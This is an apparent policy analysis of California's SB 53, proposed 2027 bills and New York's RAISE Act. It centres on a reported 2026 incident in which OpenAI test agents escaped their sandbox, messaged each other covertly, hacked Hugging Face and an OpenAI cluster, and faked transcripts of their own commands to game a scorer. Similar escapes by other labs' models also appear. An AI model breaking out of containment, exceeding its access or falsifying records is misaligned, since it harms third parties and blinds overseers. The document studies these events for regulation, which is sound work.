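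Even an expert reader would struggle to verify a summary without access to the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because others can hold its published framework against it. That deterrent is weaker when the misleading statement is in a confidential summary that almost nobody can read.

Outside testing gives better evidence. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. For an assessment METR published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. SB 53 did not require the companies to grant this access.

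Companies could also open the summaries to some scrutiny themselves. The confidentiality rules restrict what Cal OES may release, but they don't stop a developer from publishing its own filing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers base public reports on redacted versions of the quarterly ones, which would take little extra work once the confidential version exists.

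## The Hugging Face intrusion and the limits of incident reporting

During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion was the first public test of SB 53's incident reporting requirement. Cal OES, which receives the reports, took the position that OpenAI did not have to file one.

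### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' versions. It ran the models as agents, separate copies that each used software tools to work on a task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages, and began looking in other companies' systems for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release carried out most of the activity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

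The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, includes that figure.

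The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and used four accounts on four other online services. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day. The public learned about the incident in stages:

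| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an autonomous AI agent, without naming a developer |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report; OpenAI adds that the models used accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
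| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report; METR and Redwood publish 91 pages |

Fortune (2026) gives the page count for the July report, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the page counts for the August reports.

### The three kinds of incident that require harm

A critical safety incident has to involve a frontier model. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was probably a frontier model if GPT-5.6 Sol was. To qualify, the intrusion must also fit one of the four kinds of incident in the law, which New York and Illinois define in the same words.

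The first kind is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury. The agents broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but nobody has reported an injury.

The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' behaviour resembled two of the statute's routes to catastrophe, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. However, the harm was far below the required threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI analysis, describes the financial harm as limited.

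The third kind of incident is loss of control of a frontier model. The intrusion was probably a loss of control in the ordinary sense, since OpenAI did not direct the attack and did not know about it for days. But the law again covers only cases that result in death or bodily injury.

### Deception of the developer

Only the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, could plausibly apply, because it doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. The model must use deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An incident must meet every condition, and Arnold and Llerena found each of them uncertain.

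They wrote in July, when it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The models might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to complete the task. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakes, in which the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the fakes METR saw were small.

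It is less clear that the agents did this to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. According to METR, they were trying to fool the program that scored the test, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitoring system. But developers also use transcripts to find out what their models have done, and a fake transcript interferes with that whatever the agent's motive. The restriction on internet access was clearly a control, and the agents clearly subverted it by exploiting software flaws, but it is debatable whether hacking through a barrier deceives the company that put it there.

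The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. OpenAI's test measured whether models could exploit flaws in software. Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met because, as far as they know, nobody designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. OpenAI's August account also dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May, during a training run. Training is not an evaluation, so if the incident began then, it would fall at least partly outside the exclusion.

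Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and there is a large gap between this intrusion and an event that injures dozens of people.

A reasonable counterargument is that the condition concerns what an incident demonstrates about risk, and even a harmless incident can demonstrate a great deal. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the statute connects the increased risk to the manner of the deception, and the small fakes in the transcripts showed much less about catastrophic risk than the hacking did.

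OpenAI therefore had a defensible case for not reporting, though it was weaker after 26 August. Arnold and Llerena also object that the law makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer and what an incident implies about future risk. A developer often can't answer those questions until it has investigated, and one purpose of a report is to help the government answer them.

### Whether the law excludes evaluations

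Some press accounts gave a simpler reason why OpenAI did not have to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

Both descriptions overstate the exclusion, which applies only to the fourth kind of incident and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. If a developer lost control of a model during a test and somebody died, the developer would have to report it under the third kind, whatever the test was for. The exclusion also doesn't cover a hacking test in which a model unexpectedly deceives its developer.

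An earlier case comes closer to what the exclusion covers, because the researcher asked the model to escape. KQED reports that a researcher told an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to get out of an isolated system and make contact from outside. The model then went beyond the instructions and built a route to the wider internet, so even that case might be only partly excluded.

Several summaries also leave out the fourth kind of incident. KQED wrote that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly paper mentions only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. The list in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) ends with loss of control. A reader of any of these summaries would conclude that the intrusion was obviously exempt, but whether it was exempt depends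 on the fourth kind.

### The position of Cal OES

Two Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified that the public knew about the recent incidents through voluntary disclosure, not because of any legal obligation to report them. When Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal, Snow answered that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53.

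Snow did not specify which threshold. Bauer-Kahan then listed the ones she had in mind: computing power, revenue, deaths or injuries to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. Neither mentioned deception of the developer, the only kind of incident that might have applied, so the transcript doesn't show whether Cal OES had considered it.

OpenAI had not taken a public position. Its representative at the same hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security, said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the company finished investigating. But the law sets a 15-day deadline, so if the intrusion was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 19 or 20 July, the report was due by 3 or 4 August.

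The reporting period might have started earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but says the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Under SB 53, the period starts at discovery, but the law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Snow said that since the incidents, the cybersecurity centre at Cal OES had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing standard procedures for responding to reports. Snow added that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than anything it would receive under the law.

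A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but few such incidents involve a company's own models attacking someone else without being instructed to. The statement doesn't explain why this one fell outside the fourth kind.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, changed emphasis over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had more than one trigger. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a different argument for the vetoed bill, telling Mission Local that it would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take measures against loss of control. Those provisions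 might have made the intrusion less likely, whereas an incident report is filed only after an incident has happened.

Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, publicly asked California to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

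### What a report would have contained

If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion, a few paragraphs would have been enough, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note of any internal use. The table compares these requirements with what OpenAI and the outside investigators had published by the end of August.

| Subject | Report under SB 53 | Published voluntarily |
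|---|---|---|
| Dates | Date of the incident | A chronology from 12 May to 19 July |
| Internal use | Whether there was any | Which models took part, the purpose of the test, and the safeguards OpenAI had turned off |
| Number of agents | Not required | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 in the attack |
| Causes | Not required | Agents persisted with tasks that were often impossible; training may have reinforced cheating |
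| Missed warnings | Not required | An internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May |
| Monitoring | Not required | OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests |
| Response | Not required | OpenAI deactivated the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold |

The entry on monitoring may be the most useful to a regulator. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had the technology but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI could have omitted that fact from a statutory report and still included all four required items.

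A report filed on time would also have explained the attack less completely. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models trying to steal the answers to the test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. They could already produce the answers they needed, but believed OpenAI would reject answers obtained by cheating. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

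A statutory report would still have had the advantage of being mandatory, but it would have been confidential. Without voluntary disclosure, the public might have seen only an anonymised mention in an annual report the following year.

#### Limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, and concentrated on the last week. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster, and the company's investigation and planned fixes.

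The researchers' investigation left out some of the most important questions about OpenAI's conduct. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it responded. Calvin praised their work but said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. For example, the public account of why the late-May warning did not lead to an earlier response comes from OpenAI itself.

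OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The private version of METR's report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

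METR also acknowledged that the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that its researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

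Even so, the investigators provided evidence that OpenAI's summary alone would not have given, including the estimate of how many transcripts the agents had faked. They could do this because OpenAI gave them access, which SB 53 would not have required.

### Similar incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, testified on 10 August that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. It had disclosed the three cases on 30 July.

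These cases differ legally from OpenAI's. An outside company running the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so Claude did not have to escape. Guru said that the models believed they were still in an exercise, and that the names of the organisations they entered closely resembled those of the fictional targets. If so, there was little sign of deception against Anthropic. One of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 did not cover its actions.

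At the same hearing, Snow listed Meta among the companies whose AI systems had gained unauthorised access to real businesses' systems. OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape on 20 July, the day before it acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach. KQED reports that OpenAI paused the unreleased model involved in that escape, which had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

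The German case became public in September, when Reuters reported that autonomous OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident. Its 28 July update said that it had not identified any other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face breach, and mentioned a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. The German incident does not necessarily contradict that statement, since it may have been less serious, but it shows that the company's voluntary disclosures did not give readers a full list of incidents.

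Mission Local concluded that SB 53 covered none of these other incidents. That is probably right for Anthropic's three cases. The German and Meta cases are harder to judge from outside, because the fourth kind of incident depends on whether a model deceived its developer, and an investigator would need the model's records to determine that.

### Whether anyone has filed a report

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California. In his August answer, Snow neither confirmed nor denied a filing. Reports are exempt from public-records law, so Cal OES may have received some and properly kept them confidential. OpenAI could also have sent a report as a precaution without conceding that the law required one. Members of the public can use the portal too, so a report might have come from someone outside the company.

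The first official evidence should come from Cal OES's annual report to the legislature, which must cover the critical safety incidents the agency has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists nothing as filed. The report could omit the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known AI incident of the year, because Cal OES considers it below the threshold.

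### The Attorney General's investigation

Mission Local reported in September that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the intrusion. In November, his office filed a complaint whose caption cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Neither law depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the office can pursue OpenAI over the intrusion without an incident report and without disputing Cal OES's interpretation.

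A claim for failing to report would have been harder. The office would have had to contradict another state agency by arguing that the intrusion met every condition of the fourth kind of incident, and the penalty would have been at most $1 million per violation. It might instead have accused OpenAI of breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which had been in place since May. However, the framework commits OpenAI to applying its risk process to internally deployed models only "in some cases", so the office would first have had to show that the intrusion involved one of those cases.

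Bonta may also have authority under the safety commitments that OpenAI made to him and other state attorneys general when it restructured as a for-profit business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover the decisions OpenAI made before and during the intrusion, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how quickly to resume testing after finding a problem. METR and Redwood could not investigate these decisions.

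Other states also turned to general law. In a letter dated 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to stop internal tests of this kind until it could show that it conducts them safely. They also told it to preserve records on eleven subjects, including earlier intrusions by its models and any concerns about its testing safeguards.

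## Proposals to widen California's reporting duties

Critics wanted a stronger law before SB 53 took effect. ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quoted Governor Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough". After the Hugging Face intrusion, critics also complained that the law's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow. Between August and December 2026, OpenAI, the governor and legislators proposed changes.

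### OpenAI's request

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI published a request for changes to SB 53, the first from a major AI company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while training or evaluating them, before any release. It also proposed requiring stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

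The company defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the same agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was involved. The proposed security rules might still have made that break-in harder.

A duty to monitor would help reporting to Cal OES indirectly, since a developer can only report what it has noticed, but it would not itself require a report. Under this proposal, OpenAI would probably have had to monitor the tests that led to the intrusion.

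OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. It later backed the New York and Illinois laws. Under a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism", states adopt compatible rules while Congress is deadlocked, and those rules eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's conduct during the debate over SB 53, found its claim to have supported the law "a little funny". But he welcomed the specific request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

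Some observers suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of monitoring and safety staff could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in a 2025 letter to Newsom, saying that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura thinks the protections may be both necessary and commercially useful to OpenAI.

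The argument that the new duties would shield OpenAI from competition is weak as long as they apply only to frontier developers. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would have no new duties. The duties would most affect OpenAI's large rivals and any smaller laboratory that trains a model above the computing threshold. OpenAI may still benefit, because a legal duty would require its competitors to adopt these safeguards too. OpenAI has already started using them and says they have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

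The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53 remained unamended when the session ended.

### The new auditor laws and the governor's order

The legislature did pass two bills on independent auditing in August. Newsom had signed them by the middle of September, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, noted. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises them:

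- SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state certifies "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models for safety risks. If someone later sues a developer over harm, a court can treat an audit as relevant to liability but not conclusive.
- AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for people and firms that audit AI, with standards for independence and reporting, starting in 2029.

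The possible advantage in court gives a developer some reason to volunteer. It gives a company that expects a bad result very little reason.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and to study going further. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete its first tasks under the register law by 1 December 2027. Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on four possible changes to state law:

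1. placing verification organisations on-site at large frontier developers for periodic audits;
2. independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would test on an ongoing basis;
4. a wider definition of critical safety incident, covering a range of loss-of-control incidents including those companies had recently disclosed.

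The fourth proposal would directly increase what Cal OES receives. The second would make the existing documents more trustworthy, especially the confidential assessments of internal use, and could let an outsider check redacted frameworks against the originals.

### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom's office released the resulting recommendations on 18 November and summarised them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The table compares that summary with the September order. The last column is based on what SB 53 and the two auditor laws already allow.

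| Subject | Proposal | Who would act | Does it need legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers report more kinds of safety incident; the order specifically raised loss of control | Developers report to the state | Yes, because SB 53 itself defines the reportable incidents |
| Independent verification | Compulsory outside testing during training, development and deployment | The state sets baseline standards; independent bodies test against them | Yes, because SB 813 is voluntary |
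| Embedded auditors | The order raised on-site audits; the November summary calls for "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" | Verification organisations, with access from large developers | Yes, because no California law makes developers admit auditors |
| Shutdown | Developers prepare independently verified procedures for shutting down a model; the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Developers maintain the procedures; the state gives the order | Yes for a standing power, which SB 53 does not contain |

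Newsom's September order asked about verification against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate, while his office's November recommendations proposed that the state set the baseline. The difference matters because companies now choose their own thresholds, and an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a vague framework.

The proposed baseline would also apply to "all AI companies", a much larger group than the frontier developers SB 53 covers. A separate recommendation would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement (an AI model designing its own successor without human input) and to obtain more information about it.

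Most of these proposals revive SB 1047, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) observed of the September order. By Moses's account, the vetoed bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire third-party auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down promptly. SB 53 omitted all three duties. In his veto message, quoted in FPF's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Two years later, his administration has some of that evidence, mostly from incidents that companies disclosed voluntarily.

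California bills usually take effect the following January, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. Moses notes that a faster start requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route such as the budget or emergency powers. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing authority, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on legislation and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

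### The first bills for 2027

Legislators introduced bills to carry out the recommendations on 7 December. AB 1, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53 itself. Her summary, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes several changes that would give the state more information:

| Subject | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
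|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Also loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Assessment before internal use | The company follows whatever process its framework describes | Compulsory assessment for catastrophic risk |
| Outside access | None required | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
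| Emergency powers | None | Cal OES can issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

Requiring companies to assess their internal use may matter as much as the new incident rules, because a company could no longer avoid sending Cal OES a summary by skipping the assessment.

Bauer-Kahan writes that it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under SB 53, a more cautious position than Cal OES took in August. AB 1 would clarify whether similar attacks are reportable in future.

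The bill would also cover more companies. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could qualify. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill texts, that AB 1 also lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure. He supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it.

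SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes further. It would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and work on new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. These monthly figures would be easier to compare than the prose in most frameworks. But the bill would also limit the computing power companies can devote to AI research done by AI, so it is likely to meet much more resistance than a reporting rule alone would. Attorney General Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is sponsoring both bills.

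### The Carnegie Endowment's advice on the existing law

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November by Singer and colleagues, identifies three decisions that California also has to make about SB 53 as it stands: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident information by urgency. The report says these decisions will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

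The proposals leave open which companies should be covered, rather than treating the current thresholds as settled. Detail matters because the state cannot verify vague claims. Sorting reports will become more important if legislators widen the definition of an incident, because Cal OES would have more of them to review.

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's basic design but regard the law as a first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

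The report discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs. Michael Chen, an author, now works at Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also an author, is at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was in the advisory group but not an author, is now at OpenAI. All three completed their work on the report before moving, so the moves are not evidence of bias in it. They do show that the regulator, the companies and outside critics draw on the same few specialists, which is a practical problem for any plan that needs many independent auditors.

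### Narrow or wide duties

The main argument for keeping the duties narrow is cost. Continuous monitoring, resident auditors and tested shutdown procedures are expensive, while a short incident report is cheap for any company able to train a frontier model. The argument is strongest against the proposed baseline for all AI companies, since many of them have far fewer resources than OpenAI.

Making rules too early can also entrench ineffective policies, Singer and colleagues warn, although they think delay is dangerous too. Auditing is the clearest example. California has not yet published its criteria for verification organisations, and lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and what the job's pitfalls are, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If the state made audits compulsory before there were enough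 competent auditors, companies could receive certificates that meant little.

If California defines loss of control too broadly, Cal OES could receive too many minor reports. When Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment, the company rated the incident low in severity. If developers had to report every such case to the state within 24 hours, staff might take longer to notice a serious one. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring immediate reports only when a model reaches another organisation's systems or escapes its developer's monitoring, and allowing periodic summaries of other incidents.

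Binding rules may also lead to conflict with the federal government. Moses expects pushback from the US Department of Justice, whose AI litigation task force targets California's laws among others. The department would probably be more inclined to challenge a shutdown power or a limit on computing than an extra category of incident report.

The main argument for wider duties is that California learned about the 2026 incidents through voluntary, incomplete disclosures. A company under more commercial pressure, or with more to hide, could have disclosed nothing. Moses also argues that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats, so he gives priority to outside evaluators. Illinois already requires annual independent audits of its largest developers, so California would not be the first state to require them.

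On balance, the case for widening the definition of an incident is stronger than the case for requiring audits on the same timetable. A wider definition would have clear benefits and few drawbacks, and Cal OES already has a portal to receive the reports. Audits could reveal more, but they depend on a profession that California is only beginning to regulate.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Requiring more reports would not fix this. The omission matters more with a 24-hour deadline, because an early report will often be wrong about causes. METR could correct OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI still had the transcripts.

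## New York's registration of developers

By early December 2026, New York had opened registration under the RAISE Act but had received no frameworks, risk summaries or incident reports, because the requirements to submit them begin on 1 January 2027. The state has spent the autumn hiring staff to receive these documents and, in a separate office, staff to enforce the law.

### The office in the Department of Financial Services

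Governor Hochul announced DIGIT in her State of the State address early in 2026. On 21 September, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, she named Marc Gilman, the office's first full-time employee, as deputy director for the Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes Gilman as a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School.

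That background suits an office that will collect filings and check deadlines. DIGIT will need other specialists to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly for biological or hacking risks. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), local radio station WRFA's account of the September announcement, reports that department staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity were already preparing for the law, along with the state's information technology and homeland security agencies. More full-time staff were due to join DIGIT in the following weeks and months, but it is unclear how many it will have.

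The department will fund DIGIT by charging large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, according to the section reproduced on Public.Law. The section doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on something like revenue. The split matters because few companies will pay. Brookings estimated that California's law, which has the same thresholds, covers five to eight companies. They could object loudly to a growing budget, but they can't withhold the money, since DIGIT can recover unpaid assessments.

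DIGIT can also make rules, which Cal OES cannot do under SB 53. Davis Polk notes that DIGIT must first give notice of a proposed regulation and take public comments. It may not need a regulation for registration, because the Act already requires the filing to contain "all the information required by the office".

Bigger changes would need legislation. In September, Hochul said she was looking for ways to build on the Act and raised the possibility of an AI "kill switch". StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would require audits by state-licensed independent auditors, give regulators more authority over model development, and possibly limit the computing power companies use. DIGIT could therefore be given more duties before it has much experience with its current ones.

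### What a developer has to file

The registration filing is a disclosure statement about the company. None of the items listed in the Act concerns the safety of its models.

| Item | What the developer provides | How the state could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Its identity and every name under which it does business | To match a product or subsidiary to the company responsible for it |
| Addresses | Its principal place of business and each office in New York | To establish where the company operates and where to send legal papers |
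| Owners of a privately held company | Everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years | To see who can influence the developer and how that has changed |
| Owners of a publicly traded company | Everyone with a stake of 50 percent or more | To identify a controlling owner, if there is one |
| Contact persons | A first, second and third contact | To get answers from a named person, for example during an incident |

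The ownership rules will give DIGIT much more information about private companies than public ones. Private AI companies raise money often, and a new investor with more than 5 percent would probably be a material change that requires a new filing. A large public company often has no majority owner, so its list of owners may be empty. A private developer that went public could name far fewer owners in its next filing.

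The contact persons must handle inquiries from DIGIT and "other governmental entities". That could save time in an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, where a second company or another state's officials may need to reach the developer quickly.

The listed items don't include the names of the company's frontier models, the computing used to train them, or the revenue that makes the company a large developer. DIGIT could ask for these under its power to set the contents of the form. Without them, it could not easily check whether a company that didn't register should have.

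The Act excludes contact details from the published list of filers. This suggests that legislators expected the list to include more than names, since a list of names alone would have no contact details to exclude. But the Act doesn't say so directly, and DIGIT could reasonably publish only the names.

### The portal and the penalty for not filing

DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November, EconoTimes reported, citing the Department of Financial Services. Companies could begin registering then and have until 1 January, although WRFA and Spangler had written in September that the state would require registration in November.

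Neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement names any company, as Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) points out. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) does name OpenAI and Anthropic, both obvious candidates, among the companies that must register.

As of early December, no company is publicly known to have registered. This is weak evidence that none has, because the duty to publish the list takes effect only on 1 January, with the rest of the section, and the Act sets no deadline for the first list. Companies have little reason to file early, since penalties can't begin before the law takes effect.

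A developer may not operate in New York without a current filing, but DIGIT has no stated power to refuse a complete filing or to order an unregistered company to stop. After a hearing, it can impose the $1,000 daily penalty and collect fees, costs and any unpaid assessments. A full year without a filing would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large. The fines of $1 million and $3 million that Chip Dispatch associates with the portal are the limits for lawsuits by the Attorney General.

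The penalty clause is also badly drafted. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", while the duty to register applies to large frontier developers that operate frontier models. DIGIT will presumably treat the two as the same, but a company contesting a penalty could raise the difference at its hearing.

Avoiding attention is probably a stronger reason to register than the money. A company that publicly refused would stand out just as New York began enforcing the Act, and it would still owe its share of the costs.

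### The Attorney General's unit

A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it, and the unit was hiring in November.

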